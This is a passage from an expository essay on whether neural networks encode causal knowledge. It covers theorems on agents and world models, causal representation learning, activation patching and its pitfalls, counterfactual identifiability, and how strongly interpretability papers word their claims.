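Xia and colleagues test whether a graph and a dataset determine the answer to a causal question by training two neural causal models with that graph. Both models have to fit the data, but one maximizes the answer while the other minimizes it. If the two answers agree, the graph and data determine the answer. With perfect training, this test is always correct. In practice the two answers rarely match exactly, but in their simulations most of the gaps were below 0.03 when the graph and data determined the answer and above 0.03 when they didn't.

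The resulting network encodes a causal claim about diet, but the claim depends on both the data and the theory expressed in the doctor's graph. If the confounder did affect sodium, the network could fit the survey just as well and get the effect of the diet wrong.

### Agents that cope with interventions

Another theorem seems to point the other way. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that any agent that copes with enough changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it, however it was trained. In their setting, the agent makes a single decision and receives a score that depends on the decision and on the state of the environment. They assume that:

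- The decision doesn't alter the parts of the environment that affect the score. A diagnosis meets this condition, but a treatment doesn't.
- No single decision rule is best in every environment.
- The agent does well after any intervention that sets or shifts variables in the environment, including ones it can't observe, and after random mixtures of such interventions.
- The agent knows which intervention has taken place but can't retrain afterwards.

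If a network's decisions are always the best possible, those decisions determine, for almost all such problems, the causal graph and the probabilities for every variable that directly or indirectly affects the score.

The proof finds the point at which the agent changes its mind. Suppose a system has to guess whether a randomly chosen person has high blood pressure, without examining them, and scores 1 if it is right. Let p be the unknown probability of high blood pressure when everyone eats vegetables. If p is below ½, the best guess is "normal". Now mix two interventions. With probability q, the person is put on the vegetable diet, and otherwise the person's blood pressure is forced to be high. The chance of high blood pressure is then

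qp + (1 − q)

When q is small, the best guess is "high". It switches to "normal" when the sum drops below ½, which happens at q = 1 ÷ (2(1 − p)). With the true equations, p is 0.469 and the switch comes at q = 0.94. In the network without a confounder, p is 0.375 and the switch comes at q = 0.80. So anyone who varies q and finds the switch point can work out p, even though the system outputs only "high" or "normal".

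By the same procedure, the proportion when nobody eats vegetables is 0.656. The two proportions differ, so diet must affect blood pressure. In the general proof, Richens and Everitt start with the variables that directly affect the score and work backwards through their causes.

The result also holds approximately for imperfect agents. If an agent's average score is always within a small amount δ of the best possible, the errors in the recovered probabilities grow in proportion to δ, and the recovered graph may leave out weak causes. Richens and Everitt tried the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden variables.

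This theorem is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because it assumes that the agent succeeds under interventions. Richens and Everitt point out that if the training data don't determine the causes, no training method can reliably produce such an agent from those data. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have had an unfamiliar treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases affect symptoms. The theorem applies to the hospital's network only if the network would do equally well in such wards, not just predict accurately for patients like those in its records.

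The theorem's conclusion goes further than its assumption, even though anything that succeeds under every intervention must have information about interventions. The assumption concerns only how one decision changes, while the conclusion covers how all the variables behind the score affect one another. A serious limitation is the huge range of interventions the theorem assumes a system can cope with. Nobody has shown that a real system copes with all of them, and the theorem doesn't specify which causal facts a system needs if it copes with only a few. Richens and Everitt expect that such a system would still have to learn some causal facts.

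### Agents with long-term goals

The second theorem about agents, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), requires an agent to succeed at many goals in the same environment instead of coping with a changed one. The paper defines a world model as an estimate of P(next state | current state, action) for every state and action. The term has other uses, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) covers models that work with observations as well as models that work with hidden states.

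They assume an environment with finitely many states, all of which the agent can observe and can reach from any other state, and with probabilities that never change. The agent receives a goal made up of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then open the door". For every goal of up to n steps, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the recovered estimate of a probability P is then at most

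√(2P(1 − P) ÷ ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, if P is 0.5, n is 51 and the agent is as good as possible (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1. If the agent has half the best possible chance of success, the limit rises to about 0.14. Longer goals lower the limit, which is 0.05 for an ideal agent with n = 201. The limit is less informative for rare events. If P is 0.01 and n is 51, the error can be 0.02, twice the probability, so a very capable agent can encode little about unlikely events.

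As in the other proof, the experimenter offers choices and looks for a switch. Suppose a robot pushes a sticky door, and each push has a 0.7 probability of opening it. The robot has to push ten times, closing the door after each success, and can choose to aim for either at most k openings or more than k. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If k is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. If k is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7, and more pushes make the estimate more precise.

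This argument requires an agent that plans over several steps. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent cares only about the immediate result of its next action, its choices put no limits on these probabilities. They might show that one push is at least as likely to work as another, but each could still have any probability from 0 to 1.

The test used agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to achieve longer goals. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a very small environment.

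Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that can't observe everything and agents that choose partly at random. Random choices make the switch between goals less sharp, but it can still be detected. Suppose an agent's chance of success must be at least 90% of the best possible, and it can choose between a goal with a 60% chance and one with a 40% chance. It must then choose the likelier goal at least 70% of the time. Cifuentes also shows that an agent can satisfy the theorem with far fewer goals than Richens and colleagues first assumed, although their proof also needs only a small set.

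These world models contain less causal information than the ones in the 2024 theorem. They cover the effects of the agent's own actions, which is more than association. Suppose a robot can turn a heater on or off, and each state includes the room's temperature and the reading on a thermometer. The robot can learn how both numbers change after it turns on the heater without learning whether the temperature changes the reading or the reading changes the temperature. Richens and colleagues make this point about any two variables that change together. To learn which causes which, the robot would need something like an action that changes only the thermometer reading.

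### A model in the behaviour, not in a layer

Both theorems are about what an agent does, so neither shows that any layer contains a causal model. A table listing a good action for every combination of goal and history would satisfy the assumptions as well as a network would. Richens and Everitt say that the agent's decisions are "informationally equivalent" to a causal model, meaning that someone with access to all the decisions could work out the model, though the agent may never do so itself. Richens and colleagues similarly say that their theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its world model to plan.

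A probe may learn a property during its own training instead of finding it in the network. The theorems avoid this problem because Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for every agent and environment, without fitting anything to a particular one. The information about how often this door opens must therefore come from the agent's choices.

The procedure used by Richens and colleagues recovers the environment's true behaviour, which may differ from what the agent takes it to be. An agent with a mistaken model would fail at some goals, so the theorem would not apply to it. Richens and colleagues also consider a version in which the agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, whether or not that model is correct. The same procedure then recovers that model. This version is more useful for studying a network's commitments because it allows the network to be wrong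 about its environment. But it assumes that the agent has a model, which the original theorem was meant to prove.

### Causal knowledge from text

The causal hierarchy theorem applies to networks that learn from observations of the variables, such as those in the diet survey. A language model learns from text, and some of that text reports experiments. The sentence "Doctors assigned half the patients to a vegetable diet, and their blood pressure fell" is evidence about an intervention, even for a reader who never intervenes. So the theorem doesn't prevent a language model from acquiring causal information by predicting words.

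A network may also learn how to investigate causes by observing others do it. For example, a network trained on many recordings of people flipping switches one at a time to find which one controls a lamp could learn this method and use it on a new panel of switches. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023) finds that systems can learn such strategies without acting during training, particularly if the data include explanations. They still need to be able to act after training, because they have to flip the new panel's switches to find out what each one does.

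The paper leaves open whether this would work in more realistic environments. It also predicts that language models would generally develop better causal strategies if they practised acting during further training. Many current models work as agents, so results about purely passive learners may understate what those models can learn about causes.

On a harsher view, language models merely repeat what people have written about causes. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that language models "cannot be causal" and conjectures why they can seem to be. The conjecture uses a "meta" structural causal model, whose variables are facts about other causal models, such as the fact that diet affects blood pressure. This fact is about the effect of intervening on patients' diets, but when people who know it write about it, they also create an association between words in text.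 A language model can learn that association and answer correctly about diet, in the same way that it learns which city is the capital of France.

This is a good reason not to infer much from correct answers about well-known causes, but a weaker reason to deny that language models encode causal information at all. Most people also know about diet and blood pressure from reading, and we don't usually say that they only know about words. A more informative test would be whether a model can combine causal facts in ways nobody has written down. For example, we could describe an invented disease with four causes and ask what would happen if a drug blocked two of them. A model that only parrots its training text should do badly at this. However, a model might succeed by applying patterns of reasoning from other texts, and it isn't obvious that this would count as parroting.

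In 2023, Zečević and colleagues reported evidence that the models of the time were "weak 'causal parrots'", which suggests that they did not even repeat causal facts reliably. Models have improved so much since then that we can infer little from that evidence about the best ones of 2026.

### Orbits without forces

Planetary motion gives a cleaner test, because physicists know the causes. Kepler described the planets' paths as ellipses, and Newton explained them by a force that depends on the masses of two bodies and the distance r between them:

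F = G m₁m₂ ÷ r²

An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions may predict next month's position very well, but it doesn't determine what would happen if the Sun were twice as heavy. Newton's law implies that the Sun's pull on the planet would double.

Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer that predicts orbits had learned anything like Newton's law of gravitation. They reasoned that the way a network generalises from a few examples shows what it has already learned, so they trained it further on a small set of examples to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. If the network had organised its knowledge around forces, those examples should have been enough for it to predict forces elsewhere. They then searched for a short formula that fitted the forces it predicted.

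The network predicted the orbits very accurately, but the formula for its forces made no physical sense. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) examines why this failure occurred and reports that it persisted with a transformer the size of GPT-2 and up to 20 billion tokens of training data.

The result is good evidence that a network can predict accurately without having Newton's law in a readily usable form. The activations could still contain equivalent information that a little further training couldn't bring out. Early linear probes missed the Othello board because researchers looked for black and white discs instead of "mine" and "yours", and forces may similarly be the wrong thing to look for in this network.

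The causal hierarchy theorem doesn't fully explain the failure either. Newton couldn't move the planets, so he too relied on observation, but he assumed that one simple law applied to apples, moons and planets. A network's architecture and training also introduce assumptions, and these may favour a patchwork of accurate local rules. *From Kepler to Newton* looks for the explanation in these built-in preferences, called inductive biases.

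### Recovering hidden causes

In the examples of diet, doors and planets, someone had already decided what the variables were. A network that receives pixels or words has to find them first. Causal representation learning studies when this is possible. Joshi and colleagues describe its usual assumption as

x = g(c)

Here x is the data, c is a list of hidden causes, and g is the unknown process that turns those causes into data. For film reviews, the causes might include the reviewer's opinion and the topic. The aim is to reverse g and recover everything about c except the order and scale of its entries. Joshi and colleagues count these variables as causal because we can imagine intervening on them, for instance by changing a reviewer's opinion.

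As the remixing argument showed, reviews alone can't single out the right variables. Pairs of reviews can do more. Suppose that a network's activations are

h = (s + t, s − t)

where s measures opinion and t measures topic. If someone rewrites a review to raise only s by 1, the activations change by (1, 1). If someone raises only t by 1, they change by (1, −1). With enough pairs of both kinds, we can find these two directions, and from them recover s and t.

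A sparse shift autoencoder uses pairs of this kind. It looks for a set of axes such that each pair differs along only a few of them, and it needs neither labels for what changed nor a count of the concepts. Joshi and colleagues report a proof that this recovers whatever varied in the data, up to order and scale. But if every rewrite that makes a review kinder also moves it towards the acting, s and t will always rise together. The activations will then change only by multiples of (1, 0), and the method will find a single mixture of opinion and topic.

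The variables may also affect one another, so researchers have to find these relations as well as the variables themselves. For example, reviewers may be kinder when they write about acting. To find out, we would need to assign topics to reviewers and see whether their opinions changed. Editing finished reviews wouldn't help, because an editor can change the topic without changing the opinion. Joshi and colleagues note that researchers generally need data from several interventions on the hidden causes to recover both the causes and the relations between them.

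Richens and Everitt see their theorem as a justification for this field, since it implies that a system needs a causal representation to cope with many kinds of change. The theorem gives researchers a reason to look for such a representation, but it doesn't guarantee that a network trained on ordinary data has one.

### Whether a latent variable is a cause

The equation x = g(c) represents hidden variables c as causes of the data x, and many generative models have the same form. A variational autoencoder, for example, produces an image by sampling random numbers z, called latent variables, and passing them through a network. The model computes the image from z, but that doesn't establish that z stands for the causes of the image.

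But this is only the order in which the model computes things. The two networks without confounders make the problem plain. One picks a diet and then a blood pressure, the other does the reverse, and they produce the same table. Both orders can't match the world. In a variational autoencoder, z might not stand for anything at all. Training rewards the model for giving real images a high probability, which it calculates by adding up over all possible values of z:

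P(x) = ∫ P(x | z) P(z) dz

In this formula, z doesn't have to correspond to a cause, and a flexible enough network could fit the images with many different choices of z. In diffusion models, which make pictures by gradually removing noise, the latent variables can be pure noise.

Another objection is that causes come before their effects, but a latent variable such as "the ball is on the left" usually describes the same moment as the image. On this view, the ball's atoms and the light reflected from them cause the image, and "on the left" just summarizes where the atoms are. A summary of one moment could at most be a cause of later summaries. A handwritten digit has a long causal history, involving an intention, a hand, ink and a scanner, and no digit classifier is designed to model it.

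This objection would also rule out ordinary physical causes. Suppose z gives the position and velocity of a ball, and x is a single image of it from a video camera. The image doesn't show how fast the ball is moving, so z predicts the next image better than x does. Moving the ball also changes the image, but retouching the image doesn't move the ball. In a structural causal model, that makes the ball's position a cause of the image, even though position summarises a great many atoms. The position also comes before the image, because light takes a short time to reach the camera.

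The objection is right about the numbers inside the model, since changing them alters the picture the model generates, not the ball. But these numbers are vehicles for content, and their content, the ball's position, may be a cause. To show that a latent variable has this content, researchers would have to move real balls and check that the variable changes as it should, including in scenes where position and lighting no longer vary together as they did in training.

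## What counterfactual information a layer holds

Ana took aspirin and recovered. Suppose the hospital's network predicted her recovery from her record. "What if she hadn't taken it?" can then mean three things. It can mean what the network would have computed if its aspirin feature had been inactive. It can mean what the network would have predicted from the record Ana would have had without the aspirin, which might also differ in other entries, such as the length of her stay. Or it can mean whether Ana herself would have recovered. An experimenter can answer the first question in seconds, but the third remained open even after the aspirin trial.

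### One run and two rules

Suppose a layer has two neurons, each either 0 or 1, and both are 1 for a certain input. In an OR network, the next layer outputs 1 if at least one neuron is 1. In an AND network, it outputs 1 only if both are. Both networks output 1 for this input. If the first neuron had been 0, the OR network would still have output 1, but the AND network would have output 0.

The activations record what happened in one run and are the same in both networks, so they can't contain the difference. The difference is in the next layer's rule, which assigns an output to every possible pair of activations, including pairs that no input has ever produced.

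A probe that predicts a counterfactual output from a layer's activations would have learned part of what the later layers do, so its success would not show that the layer itself holds the counterfactual. Once training has fixed the weights, the output after any given edit depends only on the activations, so a powerful enough probe can always learn to predict it. In the OR network, the output with the first neuron set to 0 always equals the second neuron's activation, so a probe could predict it by copying that activation. In the AND network, the output after the same edit is always 0, so a probe could predict it without using the layer's activations.

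How much counterfactual information a layer holds therefore depends on what reads the layer and which changes we allow. In the OR network, changing both neurons changes the output, but changing either one alone does not, which is the redundancy that Mueller warns about.

### Running the network again

Joshi and colleagues call counterfactual claims about language models "largely unverifiable". In their example, a model given the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" outputs "Paris", and the question is what it would have output if layer 5 had held the activations that "The Colosseum is in" produces. Pearl's method answers such questions in three steps, which are inferring the background factors behind the actual run (abduction), changing the chosen variable (action), and working out the result with the same background factors (prediction). Joshi and colleagues argue that swapping activations performs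 only the action step, because the other two require a structural causal model.

That seems too pessimistic for this question. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) treats a network as a structural causal model whose only background factor is its input. The input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. We chose the input, so we don't have to infer it (the step called abduction), and the weights supply the equations. We can therefore run the sentence again with the new activations in layer 5. If this second run outputs "Rome", then the model would have output "Rome" had layer 5 held those activations. Language models usually pick each word at random according to its probability, so the second run also has to use the same random numbers as the first, which a program can store.

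Joshi and colleagues have a stronger argument about concepts. They point out that the result wouldn't show that layer 5 encodes location. The swap replaces everything in that layer that distinguishes the two sentences, which might include the building's age and the language people speak nearby. Even a narrower swap, along a single direction, wouldn't establish which property the direction represents. The rerun therefore shows what would have happened with the swapped numbers, but not what would have happened if the model had "thought" the tower was in Italy.

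*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) applies a stricter test, which can rule out some interpretations, to networks that predict how a scene develops. To pass, an edit must produce the whole intended sequence of later states, and its effects must differ from those of random edits and of edits with another target. For example, after an edit meant to move a ball to the left, the network should predict the ball rolling from its new position. An edit that also moved the ball's shadow would probably still pass.

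### Changing one part at a time

Researchers often measure the effect of changing each part of a network separately and then combine the results into an account of a circuit. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine when this is safe. Suppose neuron a feeds neuron b, b normally equals a, and both are 1 in the original run. Compare two possible rules for the output:

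y = a + b

y = a + b + (a − 1)(b − a)

Changing one neuron at a time can't show which rule the network follows, because the two rules agree in both cases. If we change a and let the network recompute b, then b − a is 0, and if we change only b, then a − 1 is 0. To tell the rules apart, we have to control both neurons at once. If we set a to 0 and keep b at 1, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0.

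Real networks were less extreme. Kadu and colleagues analysed 185 runs of GPT-2 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models, considering formulas up to the third degree, and found that changing one part at a time never completely hid a term of this kind. In 171 of the runs, however, the term's average squared size was more than ten times larger when both parts changed together, so experiments on single parts gave much weaker evidence about it.

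Kadu and colleagues also tested a pair of attention heads, the units that make up an attention layer. GPT-2 uses them to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the shop and John gave a drink to". The later head copies a name to the output, and the earlier one steers it away from the name that appears twice. Changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.62%, and an experiment on 24 new prompts met the limits they had set in advance. For this pair, a measurement on one head seems to still hold when the other changes. They call the result exploratory, partly because they haven't resolved how it compares with control heads.

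### Activations that never occur

An experimenter can also put a network into a state that no input would produce. Suppose the activations for one class of input all lie in a disc of radius 1 around (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge, but combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside the region of natural activations, unless that region is a box whose sides line up with the axes.

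In practice, three common methods of editing activations produced results that differed from natural activations by more than natural ones differed from each other. The methods were shifting activations by the average difference between two groups, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and swapping variables found by distributed alignment search. Some published experiments make much larger edits, multiplying a feature's activation by as much as 15.

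Leaving the natural region can be harmless. If the next layer's weights give W(h + v) = Wh, then adding v makes no difference to anything that layer computes. Grant and colleagues call a departure "pernicious" if it switches on a pathway that natural inputs don't use, or changes behaviour in a way that the experiment doesn't check. In the disc example, suppose a later neuron has the rule

f(h₁ + h₂ − 1.5)

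where f again replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum h₁ + h₂ is never more than 1.41 inside the disc, so this neuron stays at 0 for every natural input. At (1, 1) its activation is 0.5. If that neuron then produces the output that a hypothesis predicted, the experimenter has found a true counterfactual about the network, but the mechanism behind it plays no part when the network runs normally.

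Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a language model with 7 billion weights by adding a training penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones, and the edits still produced the expected behaviour just as well. Distance is only a rough guide, though. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that a large departure may be harmless, and that in a real network we have no independent record of which interventions succeed for the right reason. Researchers also find it hard to prove that a state can't occur, because they know which activations are natural only from the inputs they have tried.

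### If the person hadn't smiled

Changing what a photograph shows is harder than changing an activation, because changing one feature of the subject can change others. Suppose a network classifies faces as attractive or not, and we ask how it would have classified a particular person if they hadn't been smiling. Smiling also raises the cheeks and often opens the mouth, so we need to know what else in the photograph would have been different.

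*From Black-box to Causal-box* (Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim, 2025) examines which kinds of model can answer such questions from ordinary labelled photographs. Each model includes a classifier and an account of how the faces and photographs came about. The paper calls a class of models "causally interpretable" for a question if any two models in the class that agree on all the observational data also agree on the answer.

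They prove that no classifier that works from pixels meets this condition, whichever feature the question changes. To adapt their example, suppose that people in the photographs smile exactly when they are at a party. One network might respond to smiles and another to balloons, yet the two would agree on the rating of every photograph. If a guest had kept a straight face, the first network would have given a lower rating, but the second would not have.

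Classifiers that work from named concepts can fail too. Suppose the classifier rates a face as attractive if the person is smiling or has high cheekbones. In the data, 60% of people who smile have high cheekbones, compared with 30% of people who don't. The person in the photograph is smiling and has high cheekbones. Two accounts of faces fit these figures:

- Separate chance factors determine a person's cheekbones with and without a smile. This person's high cheekbones then tell us nothing about how they would look without the smile, and the chance that they would still be high is 30%.
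- High cheekbones require a suitable bone structure, which 60% of people have, together with either a smile or full cheeks, which half of people have. This person must have the bone structure, so the chance is 50%.

The classifier is the same in both cases, but the chance that it would still have rated the person attractive is 30% in one and 50% in the other.

Hwang and colleagues prove that a concept-based classifier is causally interpretable for a question if and only if

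T ⊆ W ∪ ND(W)

T is the set of features that the classifier uses, W is the set that the question changes, and ND(W) contains every feature that W doesn't affect, directly or indirectly. For a question about smiling, the classifier can use smiling and gender, but not cheekbones. The answer is then easy to calculate:

P(attractive without the smile | photo) = sum over g of P(attractive | no smile, g) × P(g | photo)

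In effect, we estimate the person's gender, g, from the photograph, replace "smiling" with "not smiling", and apply the classifier. Researchers need to know only what smiling affects, not how all the features affect one another. Accuracy can fall, however, because a classifier used for more counterfactual questions may have to exclude more features.

To test the theory, Hwang and colleagues generated 60,000 images of coloured digits, some with a bar at the top. The digit affected whether the bar appeared and was correlated with the colour. They trained four classifiers on different sets of these features. The classifier that used all three features was the most accurate, but estimates of how it would have responded to a different digit were very inaccurate. Those estimates were correct for the classifiers that ignored the bar. Estimates of the response to a different colour were correct for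 all four classifiers, as changing the colour affects neither the digit nor the bar.

The researchers could check these answers because they had written the program that made the images. They couldn't do this for CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. On these photographs, a classifier that used only smiling and gender consistently gave higher ratings when the researchers added a smile, while classifiers that also used cheekbones often didn't. Hwang and colleagues note that the higher ratings match common sense, but common sense about smiles is weak evidence of what a particular classifier would have done.

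The result about pixels is easy to overstate. A network that works from pixels has a definite response to the photograph the camera would have taken if the person hadn't smiled. But we don't have that photograph, and ordinary photographs of other people don't determine what it would look like. The solution also involves building a different network, so if we drop cheekbones from a classifier, we get a clear answer only about the new classifier.

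### Language models predicting themselves

With language models, researchers can often write the altered input themselves. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such inputs to train a model to predict its own behaviour. After a conversation, the model reads a claim about how it would have behaved in a changed case and answers yes or no. The correct answer comes from experiments on the changed case. The predictions serve to measure how much the model can learn from this kind of training. The paper acknowledges that they aren't useful in themselves, since anyone could run the changed case instead.

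A model that became good at this would hold information about its own responses to changed inputs, in a form it could use. But the experiments measure how often a behaviour occurs over repeated replies, 10 for the training data and 30 for the evaluation data, so they test for information about the typical effect of an intervention, not about what the model would have written in one particular reply. The paper also warns that any improvement might come from imitating the much more capable model that prepared the training data.

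### The switch and the coin

Questions about what would have happened in the world raise a problem that neither reruns nor altered inputs can solve. Imagine a machine with a switch X and a lamp Y. Each time someone uses it, the machine flips a fair coin U, out of sight. It might follow either of two rules:

Y = U

Y = X xor U

With xor, the lamp is on when exactly one of X and U is 1. Whether we set the switch to 0 or 1, the lamp comes on half the time under both rules, so we can't learn which rule the machine follows by experimenting with the switch. Now suppose that on one occasion the switch was at 1 and the lamp came on.

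| Rule | What the coin must have shown | The lamp if the switch had been at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Y = U | 1 | On |
| Y = X xor U | 0 | Off |

This is a small example of the gap between interventions and counterfactuals that the causal hierarchy theorem describes. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves a similar result for networks that predict the effects of actions, and states that neither more data nor a larger or better-trained network would help. *WhatIf* (2026) gives a version for robots that compares two models. A disturbance has the same effect under two actions in one model and opposite effects in the other.

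The problem remains even if a layer explicitly represents the background factor. Suppose a network predicts how far a cup slides by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1. After a gentle push, the cup slides 10u centimetres. After a hard push, it slides 20u centimetres in one version of the network and 20(1 − u) in another. Both versions give every distance up to 20 centimetres the same probability after a hard push, so they fit the same data equally well. If a gentle push moved the cup 8 centimetres, u was 0.8. A hard push would have moved it 16 centimetres according to the first version and 4 according to the second, and the data give us no reason to prefer either answer.

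In such cases, accidents of training may determine the answer. *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes 60 small networks, trained with different random seeds on the results of crossing pea plants. Each network had to predict what mix of round, wrinkled, green and yellow peas a different type of cross would have produced. Networks with almost the same accuracy gave noticeably different answers. When the training data included labelled examples of the other cross, the answers moved close to each other and to the proportions that Mendel's laws predict. This question is easier than the one about the lamp, however, because a gardener could answer it by making the other cross, whereas using the lamp's switch again would mean flipping the coin again.

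### Assumptions that fix an answer

Some assumptions do make individual counterfactuals answerable. Suppose the length of a headache is the sum of an amount that depends on treatment and a personal amount that doesn't:

Y = g(X) + U

Ana's headache lasted an hour and a half with aspirin, half an hour less than the average with aspirin. Headaches without aspirin last three hours on average, so if hers would still have been half an hour shorter than average, it would have lasted two and a half hours. *CAFE* (2026) proves that equations of this form, which add an individual difference to an average, determine the counterfactual for each individual when the causal graph is known. Models of this form that fit the same data can differ only by constants, which cancel in the calculation.

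The same assumption implies that the lamp would have stayed on, because the switch makes no difference to how often it lights. This is correct if the rule is Y = U. If the rule is Y = X xor U, it is wrong, but using the switch would never reveal the mistake.

With weaker assumptions, the data give only a range. In the aspirin trial, the chance that Ana needed the pill could be anything from one third to 1. *Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (2026) describes a transformer that outputs a probability distribution over quantities like this one. Its designers train it on simulated causal models drawn from a very broad collection. With enough trial data, the evidence would determine the range, but the relative probability of values inside it would still depend on which models the designers simulated most often.

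*Amortized Counterfactual Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example where a single number in the equations affects the counterfactual but not any observation or intervention. Even an ideal network trained on many such systems would have to spread its prediction over several answers. A network that gave one confident answer would be relying on an assumption that its data couldn't support.

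### Beliefs about the future

A layer can hold a lot of information about possible futures without holding any about counterfactuals. Suppose a source repeats a cycle of three symbols: a 0, then a 1, then a random bit. Someone who starts reading at an unknown point in the cycle gives each step a probability of one third. If the first symbol is a 1, it could be the fixed 1 or a random bit, and the fixed 1 is twice as likely, so the probability that a random bit comes next is two thirds. Researchers call the reader's probabilities for the three steps a belief state.

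In 2024, Shai and colleagues trained transformers on sequences from simple sources with hidden states and found that a linear map could recover the belief states from the residual stream. The belief states for different histories were arranged as the theory of optimal prediction requires, and for one source they formed a fractal.

A belief state contains more than a prediction of the next symbol. Someone who has read nothing should expect a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. So should someone who knows that the next symbol is a random bit, but that person also knows that a 0 will follow it. A layer that separates these two belief states distinguishes between whole futures, but this does not by itself show that it represents what would have happened in each of them.

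Suppose the source could produce its random bits in two ways. It could use each new coin flip directly, or it could xor each new flip with the previous random bit. Each sequence has the same probability under both methods, so an ideal network would have the same belief states. Now suppose two successive random bits were both 1. If the earlier bit had been 0, the later one would still have been 1 under the first method, but it would have been 0 under the xor method. Even a perfectly accurate probe of the belief states couldn't determine which counterfactual is right.

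We could give the network the altered history and let it continue, but its new random bits would be unrelated to the ones that actually occurred. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes this point about models that simulate the effects of actions. A counterfactual comparison requires the same hidden background in both simulated futures, and two futures may not share it even if both are plausible.

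Simulators can meet this requirement, since a programmer can run the same situation twice with the same random numbers and change only the action. In the experiments reported in *Computational Identifiability* (2026), ordinary data were enough to recover a treatment's average effect on similar individuals. Recovering its effect on a single individual required training data that included counterfactual pairs, which show the same individual with and without the treatment. A network trained on such pairs could hold real counterfactual information about the simulator in its layers. Whether that information also applied to patients like Ana would depend on whether the simulator's hidden random factors worked like theirs.

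## What an interpretation of a trained model may claim

Papers about trained networks often make claims such as "this model represents sentiment" without stating which kind of question the evidence answers. The evidence might be a probe's accuracy, an edit that changes the output, or a match with a simpler causal model, and each of these supports a different conclusion.

### One claim, three experiments

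Joshi and colleagues give the example of a linear probe that reads the activations in layer 12 of a language model and labels new sentences positive or negative with 92% accuracy. This shows that a weighted sum of those activations can predict the sentiment of sentences like those in the test. It doesn't show that the model uses the information, or even that "sentiment" is the right name for it. If the positive sentences also happened to be more formal, the probe might be detecting formality. The label given to a feature therefore depends on the set of examples, and a different set might justify a different label.

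In a steering experiment, a researcher adds a multiple of a direction v to the activations, changing h to h + αv, and finds that the model writes kinder reviews as α grows. This shows that v can control the tone of the texts tested. But the model may not rely on v when it runs normally, and v may mix sentiment with something else, such as enthusiasm. The evidence that v represents sentiment would be stronger if v also worked on other kinds of text and changed little besides sentiment.

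A test of causal abstraction needs a hypothesis about the steps of the computation. Suppose a model is given a film review and asked either "Did the reviewer like the film?" or "Did the reviewer dislike it?" The hypothesis is that the model first computes the reviewer's opinion, S, and then compares S with the question. The researcher copies the activations that supposedly hold S from a run on a positive review into a run on a negative one. The answer should change from "no" to "yes" for the first question and from "yes" to "no" for the second. An edit that only made "yes" more likely would pass the test with the first question but fail it with the second.

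If the swaps keep producing the predicted answers, those activations play the role of S for these reviews and questions. Other activations might play it too, and the result means little if the mapping is so flexible that any algorithm would pass. With a simple mapping, though, the swaps are much better evidence for "represents" than the other two experiments. They still don't test Harding's condition that a representation can be wrong. That would require a review that the model misreads, such as a sarcastic one.

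### From an effect to a mechanism

Hu and colleagues propose principles for using results like these to explain how a network works. Researchers should first ask how far a result depends on the way they measured it, since the effect of swapping activations can vary with the replacement and the measure of success. They should then ask which unit to study, whether the network uses the information, what role each part plays, how the roles depend on one another, and what stays the same across networks and training runs. After answering the last question, they may need to go back and choose a different unit.

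Experiments on zebra finches show why a change in behaviour after disabling a part doesn't establish what that part does. When researchers suddenly silence a certain region of the bird's brain, its singing suffers at once. If they destroy the region, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. Sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so its effect overstates what the region itself contributes.

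In the second case, mice had to wait before moving, and activity in both halves of a motor area predicted which movement they would make. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity soon returned to the right pattern. When they silenced both, the pattern had not returned by the end of the wait. Either half could maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing only one half would not have shown whether it recovered by itself or with input from the other.

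Researchers could run the same comparison on two layers that both seem to represent sentiment, by disturbing each alone and then both together. The principles help researchers design such experiments but don't specify how much evidence is enough. Hu and colleagues accept that a single study may answer only some of the questions.

### An audit of 186 claims

Joshi and colleagues checked how often papers describe their results in stronger terms than the evidence supports. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the internal workings of models and gave each claim two scores on the causal ladder. One was for the method, with 1 for association, 2 for intervention and 3 for counterfactual, and the other was for the wording. The gap is then

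gap = max(0, wording − method)

If a paper uses a trained probe to conclude that the model "encodes" plural subjects, its method scores 1 and its wording scores 3, so the gap is 2.

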